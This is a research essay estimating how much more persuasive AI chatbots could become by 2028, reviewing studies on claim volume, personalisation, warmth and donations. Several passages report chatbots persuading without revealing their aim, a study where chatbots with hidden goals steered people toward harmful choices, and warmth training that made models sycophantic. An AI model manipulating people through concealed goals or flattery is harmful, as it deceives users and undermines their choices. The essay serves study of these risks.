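*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, six or seven replies of 294 words, about 1,900 words in total, take eight minutes to read. In a 14-minute conversation, that leaves six minutes for the person to think and type. Twice as much text would take 16 minutes to read, longer than the whole conversation.

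This limit is inferred from averages, and nobody has tested it directly. The 14-minute median combines chats with AI and with human persuaders, so the AI chats may have been shorter or longer. Some participants surely skimmed, but if they were already doing so at 37 claims, much of any additional text would go unread.

A model could also pack its claims more tightly. The unrestricted AI made about one claim for every 50 words, while the slowed AI, forced to be brief, made one for every 30. At that density, and assuming the two kinds of chat had similar numbers of turns, an unrestricted model could fit about 64 claims into the same reading time. That is less than twice as many as before and would add about 2 percentage points. Dense text is harder to read, so the real gain might be smaller.

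Adding 2 pp to the 13.9 pp that AI averaged against a neutral chat gives about 16 pp, short of the 18 pp that the 2028 forecast requires. Longer conversations could close the gap if people were willing to stay. Otherwise, a model would have to find better claims for each person, or persuade in some way that doesn't depend on the number of claims. More capable models might do either, but if the trend so far came largely from supplying more facts, it is weak evidence that they will.

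### Does persuasion by facts speak well of human reason?

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, discusses the Levers study and Lin and colleagues' experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. He welcomes the finding that facts account for most of the persuasion. He argues that chatbots persuade as people do, by giving evidence and making arguments, rather than by using secret words that unlock a person's mind, and that they can do it with far more people at once.

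Stafford responded to the contest in much the same way. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes his commentary, in which he writes that if persuasion requires evidence, what people can be talked into "will ultimately ground out on what can reasonably be claimed about reality".

That conclusion depends on people being able to tell good evidence from bad, and in the contest they mostly couldn't. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly with changes of opinion. The total number of claims predicted persuasion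 better than the number of accurate ones did.

Stafford thinks that people bring some trust to a conversation with a chatbot and will withdraw it if chatbots keep misleading them. He compares chatbots with books, which people have been able to fill with lies for centuries without gaining the power to make readers believe anything they write. A single 14-minute conversation can't refute his claim, which is about what people will learn over several years.

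But people have to discover the errors before they can learn from them. Someone whose chatbot recommends a restaurant that closed last year will find out when they get there, but someone given a wrong figure for the cost of housing asylum seekers may never find out. Political persuasion consists largely of claims like the second. Journalists and fact-checkers could expose a widely used chatbot that was often wrong, but they would struggle to expose a campaign's chatbot whose conversations they couldn't see.

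Stafford is right that the models seem to persuade by giving reasons, so a model with nothing to say about an issue would presumably do badly. But the contest gives little support to his hope that whoever is right will have the advantage. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the humans, and others were far less accurate. For now, accuracy seems to depend much more on the people who build and instruct the models than on resistance from listeners.

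### What gets people to sign a petition

Hackenburg's petition experiments, reported in April 2026, measured both opinions and actions among 14,779 people in Britain. A chatbot tried to persuade some of them to sign a real petition, such as one against facial recognition or one for protecting trees, without revealing this aim. The control group chatted about a neutral subject such as recycling. Everyone could then sign by entering a name and email address, which went to the organisation's petition page.

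The chatbots raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 pp in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 pp in the second, in March 2026. Between the two, the researchers changed two of the eight petitions, some of the models and most of the instructions, so the difference doesn't measure six months of progress. One instruction, to give facts about the issue, appeared in both experiments. Its effect rose from about 12 to 16 pp, but the new petitions could explain even that smaller rise.

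The first experiment also included a more tedious task, in which people could click repeatedly to earn the organisation 3p per click, up to £3. The chatbots increased clicking, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when a single petition about child poverty was excluded. The evidence is therefore strongest for an action that takes a few seconds.

The first experiment found a near-zero correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signatures, but with only 15 data points, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.55. The second experiment found a correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies, with an even wider range of compatible values. Both experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

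There is better evidence that information affects attitudes and actions differently. In the first experiment, the combinations from which people reported learning more also tended to raise support for the petition more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15. Both correlations were almost the same in the second experiment, and sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large twice.

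The second experiment compared eight strategies, each with about 1,000 people:

| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do | Rise in signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among all the other strategies | 23.7 pp |
| Concrete plans | Get the person to settle when, where and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Growing commitment | Lead from shared values to intentions and then a pledge | 20.6 pp |
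| Emotion | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images | about 19 pp* |
| Identity | Treat the person as someone who acts on their values | about 19 pp* |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how not acting would feel | about 19 pp* |
| Information about impact | Show what one person's action achieves | about 19 pp* |
| Information about the issue | Give facts and expert findings about the cause | 16.2 pp |

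*The average for these four strategies together, worked out from the overall effect of 19.7 pp on the assumption of equal groups.

Giving people facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures. Even so, it raised signing by more than two-thirds as much as the best strategy did. Much of the effect may have come from something all eight strategies shared, such as several minutes of friendly attention before a request. The experiment had no group in which the chatbot simply asked people to sign, so it can't show how much the strategies added to the effect of the request itself.

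The differences at the top of the table are also uncertain. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two strategies is up to about 4.4 pp. The combined strategy clearly beat issue information, by 7.5 pp, but its 2.5 pp lead over concrete plans could be due to chance. Giving a model every technique at once may have achieved little more than giving it a single good technique.

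The emotional strategy did well enough, but it tested emotional appeals rather than emotional skill. The chatbot had instructions to stir up feelings about the cause. A model could do that by giving everyone the same harrowing description, without detecting whether a particular person was moved, bored or annoyed.

Strategies whose effects on attitudes ranged from almost nothing to a quarter of a standard deviation all raised petition signing by 16 to 24 percentage points. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the petition, so the chatbots may mainly have prompted them to do something they were already willing to do. If so, a more capable model might not get many more signatures than a mediocre one.

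### Raising money

The contest's fourth experiment weakens that conclusion, because the choice of persuader mattered a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, each person chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers or a neutral chatbot. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

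Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, a lead of 14.7p for the AI. Clark, in *Import AI 462*, puts the lead at 10.8p, using the June version of the paper, which the researchers revised in November.

Six more people in every hundred gave something after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser. Nobody could give more than £1, so these extra donors can account for at most about 6p of the 14.7p lead. The rest must have come from larger gifts.

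The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, the "information about impact" strategy from the petition experiments. Yet when people rated their partners afterwards, the AI's largest leads over the canvassers were for helping them form a plan and building their commitment, rather than for information about impact. Those two strategies also produced the most signatures when used alone. The ratings are only weak evidence that the AI won by being better at asking, because people rated it above the canvassers on every item, including being empathetic and enjoyable to talk to, and someone who has just given away most of a bonus may be inclined to rate everything about the conversation highly.

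The experiment also doesn't show that throughput explains the lead, because the researchers didn't include a slowed AI this time. The canvassers were typing to strangers, which is very different from their usual work. AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36 of their own money, while these participants were deciding what to do with a pound they had just received. The experiment is good evidence that a 2026 model can get more small donations than professionals can in a text chat. It is harder to say whether a 2028 model would get even more, because nobody has yet compared successive models on the same request for money.

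## Estimating what personalisation adds

Even if people have no time to read more claims, an AI could choose better ones for each person, and knowing more about the person should help. A chatbot arguing for more railway spending could talk to a commuter about fares and to a retired farmer about rural stations, and neither would have to read the part meant for the other.

How much personalisation helps presumably depends on what information the model has about the person. It might have demographic facts such as age and party, opinions the person has stated, a personality profile, or facts inferred from conversation. The newest assistants can also draw on months of past conversations and on connected accounts. Researchers have mostly tested demographics and stated opinions, which are the easiest data to collect, and have hardly tested long conversation histories.

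The gain from personalisation is how much more persuasive a model is with data about the person it is trying to persuade than without it. Several well-known results instead compare a personalised model with a human, so they also include any advantage the unpersonalised model has over a human.

### Demographic facts

The best-known result of this kind comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people took part in short, timed online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The software assigned each person a side at random and matched them with either GPT-4 or another participant. Half of the opponents could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Everyone rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after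 the debate.

When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who had no facts. Salvi and colleagues also express this as a win rate. Leaving out ties, the personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time, or about two times in three. The conversion is

win rate = odds ratio / (1 + odds ratio) = 1.812 / 2.812 ≈ 0.644.

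GPT-4 without the personal data also did somewhat better than the humans. Its odds were 21.9% higher, a win rate of 55%, but with so few debates that lead could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives an odds ratio of about 1.49 between the two versions of GPT-4, or a win rate of 60% for the personalised version. This 60% is the estimate of what personalisation adds, because the 1.812 also includes the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4.

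Even the 60% is uncertain. The original article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them (P = 0.04). In *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) changed this to P = 0.07 after finding a calculation error. They no longer conclude that personalisation gave GPT-4 an additional advantage. The corrected interval corresponds to a win rate between 49% and 69%. Each version of GPT-4 had only 150 debates, far too few to measure a modest difference.

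### Stated opinions

The Levers study was much larger and compared the same persuasive AI with and without personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. The simplest added the person's initial rating and reasons to the model's prompt. Another fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with personal data. The third gave the data to the reward model, so that its choice among draft replies could depend on the person. The last two methods also used nine other items, including age, party, trust in AI and how important the issue was to the person.

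Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64). The gain is probably real, but the instruction to supply facts and evidence added about five times as much without any personal data.

At first sight, this contradicts the debate experiment. A rough conversion to the same units makes the conflict look much smaller. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues found that the personalised GPT-4 moved people 0.36 points further than humans did on the five-point scale, or about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Personalisation accounts for about two-thirds of that advantage when measured in logarithms of the odds:

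ln(1.49) / ln(1.81) ≈ 0.67.

So about 3 of the 9 points come from comparing GPT-4 with humans, which leaves about 6 for personalisation. Converting the corrected interval in the same way gives a range from roughly zero to 12 points. The Levers study's 0.43 is near the bottom of that range, so the two experiments are compatible. Because the Levers estimate is much more precise, a precision-weighted average of the two would be almost exactly 0.43.

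Sampling error might not be the whole explanation, because personal data may have been more useful in the debates. Participants there argued for assigned sides, so their messages revealed little about what they thought. In the Levers study, people discussed their own opinions for an average of seven turns, and a model without personal data could learn a good deal about them from their replies, so the six facts would add less there.

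Message length may matter too. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to pick one argument. The models in the Levers study could offer many arguments and let the person find the one that mattered to them. If that is the explanation, personalisation would be most valuable in short exchanges, such as text messages or brief voice calls, and least valuable in the long, dense conversations where AI has achieved its largest effects.

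Salvi and colleagues found that the texts GPT-4 wrote with and without the six facts were stylistically very similar, which is evidence against a large effect in the debates. Their analysis counted features such as pronouns, emotional tone and analytical language, so it could have missed a change in which argument GPT-4 chose. But since GPT-4 wrote almost the same way in both conditions, personalisation probably did not add 6 points.

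### What happens when the profile is wrong

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested personalisation on real but tiny donations. Their two experiments had 658 and 642 American participants. Each person read six short social media posts for cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic. Others addressed the reader's own group, one of 24 defined by age, gender, political leaning and religiosity. A third kind addressed a group the reader didn't belong to, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

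In the first experiment, correctly personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely personalised posts did worse. In the second, people gave 13.7% of their bonus to each correctly personalised post, 11.1% to each generic post and 11.0% to each falsely personalised one. Correct personalisation therefore increased donations by nearly a quarter, or about 0.25 cents per post.

That improvement is hard to credit to the AI, because Caffier and colleagues reused the first experiment's AI posts, written by GPT-4.5, in the second. The human writers changed from students and graduates trained in behavioural science to ordinary Americans, who addressed people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes. The 13.7% is an average across human and AI posts, and the experiment was too small to show whether personalisation helped one kind more than the other. The difference between the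 two experiments could also be due to chance.

In the second experiment, correctly personalised AI posts were rated no more persuasive than generic ones (4.93 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale). Falsely personalised AI posts scored 4.55, and they also did worse in the first experiment. Human-written posts showed no such drop in either experiment. Perhaps GPT-4.5 followed its instructions more literally than the human writers did, filling posts with references to faith or youth that seemed odd to readers who weren't religious or young.

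A model that personalises on the basis of a guess therefore takes a risk. If the guess is right with probability p, a correct guess adds g and a wrong one costs h, the average gain is

p × g − (1 − p) × h.

If g and h are equal, a guess is worth acting on only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The penalty for a wrong guess is probably smaller in practice than in these experiments, where the false profile was wrong about several traits at once. A chatbot might get only one fact wrong, and when it is unsure it can avoid the risk by asking the person or using a generic argument.

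### Personality profiles

The idea of matching messages to personality is older than chatbots, but language models made it easy because they can rewrite the same appeal for every kind of reader. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported four studies in which ChatGPT wrote messages for people with different personality traits, moral values and political orientations. The messages, which covered consumer products, politics and health, influenced people's attitudes and what they said they intended to do.

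*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that those personalised messages outperformed non-personalised ones, and contrasts this with an experiment by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3's personalised messages did only modestly better than a well-crafted generic one. The quality of the generic message probably explains some of the disagreement in this literature. A carefully written appeal will beat a bland one, and personalised appeals are likely to be written with more care, or at least with more instructions.

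Their own advertising experiments are often relevant to how well AI writes adverts, but they provide little evidence about how much personalisation adds. In the first, 400 people chose between AI-written and human-written adverts aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism. The AI's adverts won 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In the second, with 800 people, the adverts used general principles such as authority, consensus and scarcity, and the AI's won 59.1% of the time.

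Meguellati and colleagues never compared a personalised advert with a generic one, so their results don't show that general persuasion works better than personalisation. The 51.1% could mean that personalisation did nothing, or that it helped the AI and the humans equally. The second experiment also added images, and the researchers had published a version of the first in 2024, so the improvement from 51% to 59% has several possible causes.

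Nobody seems to have tested whether a personality profile makes a frontier model more persuasive in a long conversation. Existing studies used single messages and mainly measured ratings and stated intentions.

### Facts inferred from conversation

A persuader can sometimes infer personal details without a questionnaire. Someone who mentions the school run probably has children, and Salvi and colleagues cite research in which AI systems inferred personal traits from Facebook likes, Reddit posts and the pictures people liked on Flickr. If models can do this reliably during a conversation, personalisation would no longer require data collected beforehand.

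AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a guessing game in which players had to work out personal facts that the people they were talking to tried to conceal. The game involved 5,060 conversations and 35 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Humans guessed correctly 53% of the time and the best frontier model about 57%. Open models that the researchers fine-tuned for the task reached up to 74%.

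The result for frontier models leaves little room for a steep upward trend. If each question had two equally likely answers, random guessing would score about 50%. Even if the models from mid-2024 did no better than chance, more than two years of releases would have added at most about 7 points. The 4-point lead over humans is not very secure either, because the best of many models will usually have had some luck. If the 35 models had shared the conversations equally, each would have had about 145, giving its score a margin of error of 8 points.

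Fine-tuning made a much larger difference. The fine-tuned models either noticed clues that frontier models missed or got people to reveal more, so frontier models were falling well short of what was possible. The Levers study similarly found that, for persuasion itself, changes in post-training could outweigh a hundredfold increase in scale. A forecaster who looked only at general-purpose models would therefore underestimate what a determined developer could achieve. If a right guess gains g and a wrong guess loses g, going from 57% to 74% accuracy would more than triple the average value of acting on a guess, from 0.14g to 0.48g.

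Most people don't try to hide anything from their chatbot, so their attributes should be easier to infer from ordinary conversation. *IP-Dialog* (2025) had people and models infer a user's attributes from earlier dialogues, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did better than the human annotators. On 50 questions that required using such inferences, for example to predict the user's preferences, GPT-4o scored 81.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.4% and the humans 68.8%. However, the dialogues were synthetic, and dialogues written to contain clues about a person's job or health are probably more revealing than real ones.

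Both tests measured whether models can infer facts about people. No published experiment seems to have measured whether those inferences made a model more persuasive. This would be difficult to test, because a model that adapts well to a conversation is already using such inferences, and researchers can't easily stop it from doing so.

### Months of memory and connected accounts

Assistants that people use every day don't need to guess as much about them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) lists their main sources of personal data: memory of earlier conversations, information users enter themselves (as in ChatGPT's "custom instructions" or Gemini's "personal context"), and data from other companies' apps. Personal agents can have broader access. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that OpenAI's Dots, a rival to Meta's agent Muse,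 can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects.

The information available to an agent depends on which permissions the user grants. With access to an inbox and a calendar, it could in principle find details of someone's mortgage, their child's school, a hospital appointment and the charities they already support. The questionnaires in the persuasion experiments collected far less. The inbox and calendar would also show when things happened, so the agent could bring up childcare policy in the week a nursery raised its fees.

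A long memory could include a record of how a person has responded to arguments before, which would be more useful than facts about her. A 45-year-old accountant might care most about cost, fairness or what her sister thinks, and her age and job are poor guides to which. Fifty earlier conversations in which she did or didn't change her mind would be much better evidence.

Akbulut and colleagues ran what is probably the closest experiment so far. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. In one group, the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions. In the second, it received a summary of them, and in the third, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, habits and psychology.

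Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close to them people found the chatbot. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they shared about themselves. An assistant that gets people to disclose more will have more personal information to use in later persuasion. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which the paper describes, also varied whether a chatbot could see previous chats. This memory made people more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool, but it had no effect on how appealing they found it.

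Neither result shows whether memory makes a chatbot better at changing opinions. Akbulut and colleagues did not try to persuade anyone of a political position, and their chatbots had at most four earlier sessions to remember, all on the same subject. They also designed the study to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be 7.5 pp, so the study would probably have missed a gain as small as the one in the Levers study.

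The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues measured opinions, but none of its comparisons isolates how much knowing its users helped the assistant persuade them. The small effect of the assistant's hidden persuasion is therefore only weak evidence that memory adds little to persuasiveness.

### How much could better data add?

A simple model helps to show what the missing experiments might find. Suppose a chatbot can choose among k arguments that work equally well on average, but each person responds to some of them more than to others. Let τ be the standard deviation of those individual differences, in percentage points, and let r be the correlation between the chatbot's predictions and people's true responses. Choosing the argument with the highest predicted effect then adds about

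r × τ × c,

where c depends only on the number of arguments and is about 1.42 when there are eight.

If τ were 3 points and r were 0.1, the gain would be 0.43 pp, the same as in the Levers study. Raising r to 0.5 with much better data would increase the gain to 2.1 pp, and perfect prediction would increase it to 4.3 pp. The values of τ and r are illustrative, because nobody has measured either for a frontier model. If people respond to arguments in much the same way, so that τ is 1 point, even perfect prediction would add only 1.4 pp. The case for personalisation therefore depends on how far responses differ between groups of people, which Salvi and colleagues note is disputed among researchers.

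The formula also shows why personal data can add less than it seems to. By the middle of a conversation, a chatbot that makes good use of what the person says already has a reasonable r, so a file on that person helps only as far as it raises r further.

The last column of this table gives rough judgements of how much each kind of data could add to the persuasiveness of a text conversation with a frontier model in 2028.

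| What the model knows | Best evidence on the gain from having the data | Plausible gain in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | Salvi and colleagues: 60% win rate over generic GPT-4 (interval 49% to 69%) | 0 to 0.5 pp |
| Stated opinions, often with demographics | Hackenburg and colleagues: 0.43 pp | 0.2 to 1 pp |
| Personality profile | Better results for single messages; no trial in long conversations | 0 to 1 pp |
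| Facts inferred from conversation | No trial of persuasion | 0 to 1 pp |
| Months of memory and connected accounts | No trial of persuasion | 0 to 3 pp, most likely about 1 pp |

These gains can't be added together because they overlap. An assistant with access to someone's email, for example, will usually know their age and politics too. The estimate for long memory is higher than the others mainly because a record of past responses is a different kind of evidence from a list of traits. Someone who thinks people mostly respond alike should put that estimate closer to zero. On the central estimate, personalisation would supply about a third of the 3 pp that the 2028 forecast requires from personalisation and emotional skill together.

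An experiment could replace most of this guesswork. Volunteers would agree to share their real chat histories with a persuasive model, and researchers would randomly give the model each volunteer's own history, somebody else's or none. The group with somebody else's history would show how much a wrong profile reduces persuasion. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed for the 2028 forecast, the researchers would need about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3 pp, and about 6,300 in each group for the same chance of detecting a gain of 1 pp.

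## Estimating what emotional skill adds

If personalisation supplies about 1 pp of the 3 pp that the 2028 forecast requires, emotional skill has to supply most of the rest. It seems a promising source. For example, a chatbot arguing for a hospital merger might detect that someone is frightened of losing the local emergency department, and discuss ambulance times before the budget.

People use "emotional intelligence" to mean at least three things: scoring well on tests of emotional understanding, coming across as warm, and changing what someone thinks or does by responding to their feelings. Only the third is persuasion, and a model could improve at the first two without becoming more persuasive. Gausen (2025) also treats persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate capabilities in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research.

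### Tests of emotional understanding

A typical test question describes a situation and asks what the person in it feels, or what would help. It might describe a woman whose colleague has taken credit for her work and offer four ways for her to deal with her anger. The test's designers use psychological theory or expert judgement to choose the right answer.

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 81% on five emotional intelligence tests, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies. Newer models probably score higher, but the average can rise by at most 19 points, so these tests will be of little use for tracking progress up to 2028.

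High scores on emotional understanding haven't reliably come with greater persuasiveness either. Despite the models' 25-point lead over humans on emotional understanding, models from roughly the same period only tied with humans at persuasion in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because the meta-analysis included some older models and different people.

The tests also leave out much of what a persuader has to do. A test question sets out the relevant facts in a short paragraph. In a real chat, someone types "fine, whatever", and the model has to work out whether they are bored, offended or giving in. It then has to find something to say that will shift their opinion, and reading them correctly doesn't tell it what to say.

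### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

The best evidence on warmth comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. The friend-like versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. The tool-like versions were formal and did none of this. Half the participants discussed their emotional lives and the other half British politics.

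Every version ran on the same model, Llama-3.1-70B. To vary its friendliness, the researchers altered the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. They first trained a list of numbers, v, on thousands of paired replies, one friendly and one distant. Adding v made the friendly reply more likely, and subtracting it made the distant one more likely. During the trial, one layer of the model replaced its usual values, h, with

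h + λv,

where λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. This gave the researchers a dial for friendliness that barely affected the model's scores on most general tests. It was also harder to override than a written prompt, because asking the chatbot to act more like a friend or a tool had little effect.

The table compares the two friend-like settings with the two tool-like ones, using scales from 0 to 100.

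| What people reported | Friend-like minus tool-like | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (could be zero) | No clear change in the gap |
| They felt understood | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for friendlier ones |
| They felt sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for friendlier ones |
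| The chatbot was more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change after the first week |
| They would seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for earlier answers |

The friend-like versions lost most of their early lead on engagement. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the tool-like versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the tool-like versions more engaging over time.

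Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose instead, by an average of 1.9 points a week. Kirk and colleagues see this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which psychologists also find in addiction. By their count, friend-like versions led one extra person in every 23 to become sadder about the conversations ending while enjoying them less. That count includes even slight changes in either direction. The rise in sadness came mainly from the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, so some of it may be ordinary regret.

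A behavioural test gave a less clear result. At the end of the trial, participants could finish immediately or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Overall, 44% said goodbye, with no reliable difference between the friend-like and tool-like versions. The rate was highest at a moderately friendly setting but also fairly high for the coldest version.

Warmth can also make a chatbot seem to know more about someone than it does. When chatbots had no memory of earlier sessions, users rated the friend-like versions 13 points more personalised than the tool-like ones. A company that judged personalisation by asking users whether they felt known could therefore mistake friendliness for better use of personal data.

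### Friendliness may already be near its peak

Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. People seem to like a moderately friendly chatbot and find a very friendly one off-putting.

Kirk and colleagues also used an AI judge to rate the friendliness of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a scale from 1 to 10. It rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median model from 2025 was about as friendly as their own model at λ = 0.28. In a separate check, raising λ by 1 added about 2.4 points on a similar scale. Getting from 0.28 to the peak at 0.5 would therefore take roughly

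(0.5 − 0.28) × 2.4 / 0.95 ≈ 0.6 years.

This calculation is rough because the two ratings used different judges and prompts. But if the trend continued, typical models reached the most appealing level of friendliness during 2026. Any persuasive benefit that depends on being likeable may then have little room left to grow, even if models keep getting better at recognising what people feel.

### Did the friendly versions change more minds?

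The paper by Kirk and colleagues reports on attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, but not on persuasion, although the trial collected data on it. In the political conversations, the chatbot argued for a policy, and people rated their support before and after. Weekly tasks were also designed to influence their moral judgements, their willingness to stay in the study and how much of a £5 bonus they would give to charity. The researchers left the results of these tasks for a separate paper.

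The political ratings could give a fairly precise estimate of the difference between friend-like and tool-like versions. In the political half, about 400 people talked to each type. If their final ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed for the 2028 forecast, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of 2.8 pp with one conversation per person. Each person had up to 20 conversations, which should narrow the margin considerably.

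Even then, the trial would measure the effect of friendliness rather than emotional skill. The friendliness setting stayed the same whether someone was grieving, joking or in a hurry, whereas a skilled persuader would presumably know when to be less chummy and just answer the question.

### Warmer models give way more easily

Warmth could even make a model less persuasive. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested its side effects in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They told a model to rewrite ordinary chatbot replies to sound more caring and validate the user's feelings without changing any facts, then trained five models on the results. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and affirmed users' false beliefs more often, particularly when the user sounded sad.

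Kirk and colleagues found the same tendency by a different method. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 37% to 89% on their tests as they increased λ from −1.5 to 1.5, a wider range than in their trial.

A chatbot that tells a worried father he is right to distrust a vaccine has failed to persuade him to vaccinate his daughter. It may have strengthened his existing view, which is also influence, and possibly harmful. But most persuasion experiments give the model a position to defend, and the 2028 forecast would use such experiments. A model that gave way to people who disagreed would do worse in them.

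Warmth doesn't require agreement. Good doctors are kind to patients while telling them things they don't want to hear, and a developer could try to train a model to do the same. Ordinary warmth training apparently isn't enough by itself.

### Emotional appeals and donations

Two experiments from Delft University of Technology varied the emotional tone of a chatbot raising money for animals. In the earlier one, *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 344 people talked to either an optimistic or a pessimistic chatbot. Those who talked to the optimistic one trusted it more and felt closer to it, but did not say they would give more money. Some people saw a happy or distressing picture beforehand, which seems to have backfired, because those who saw no picture gave more and felt more empathy.

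The later experiment, *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing emotion against argument. Eight versions of GPT-4o each spent three minutes asking for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. Half used personal stories and expressions of grief or joy, and the other half used statistics and research. The 360 participants then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give.

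The emotional versions raised no more money than the rational ones and produced no more trust or empathy, and people considered them slightly less competent. Versions with a pessimistic tone worsened people's mood and reduced their trust but raised slightly more money, though that difference was borderline statistically significant. If trust had been the main driver of donations, the pessimistic versions should have raised less.

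In the same experiment, people gave on average €1.89 more for each extra point of empathy they felt for the cause, and €1.00 more for each extra point of closeness they felt to the chatbot. These correlations don't establish that emotional connection increased giving, because an animal lover will probably feel more empathy and give more whichever chatbot they meet. Comparing the randomly assigned chatbots is a better test of cause and effect, and that comparison showed no reliable benefit from the emotional style.

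Neither experiment rules out a modest benefit. About 180 people encountered each style in the 2026 study. If donations had a standard deviation of €3, the margin of error on the difference would be about 60 cents, or 6% of the €10. The money was also imaginary. Like the petition experiments, both studies tested emotional appeals rather than emotional skill.

### Psychological tactics and hidden goals

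*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested tactics aimed more directly at people's weaknesses. The 233 participants each made three hypothetical decisions, either about purchases or about personal problems such as conflicts with other people. The paper calls the second kind "emotional", which refers to the subject matter and not the chatbot's skill. A neutral chatbot tried to help. A manipulative one had a hidden goal of steering people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, including charm and guilt.

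| Chatbot | Switched to a harmful option, personal decisions | Switched to a harmful option, financial decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12.8% | 28.3%* |
| Hidden goal | 42.3% | 61.4%* |
| Hidden goal and psychological tactics | 41.5% | 59.6% |

*The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3%.

The hidden goal made a large difference to these choices, and adding the tactics made no further difference. This may be because a model with a hidden goal already uses charm and reassurance without a list of tactics. The list may also make the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 29% of people who used the chatbot with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who used the one with only a hidden goal, though these percentages represent just a handful of people.

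The study was too small to show that tactics are useless. Each group had about 39 people making three decisions, so the margin of error on the difference between the two manipulative chatbots is at least 12 points. The gap between the manipulative and neutral chatbots is much larger, but partly because the neutral one guided people away from bad choices. The gap would probably be smaller if the comparison group had received no advice.

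Some positive results are hard to credit to emotional skill because the chatbot also had good arguments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach" and shift people's ratings of immoral acts within five minutes. The instructions also suggested raising foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and neglected alternatives. The arguments alone may have changed people's views.

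### More effect per conversation, or more conversations

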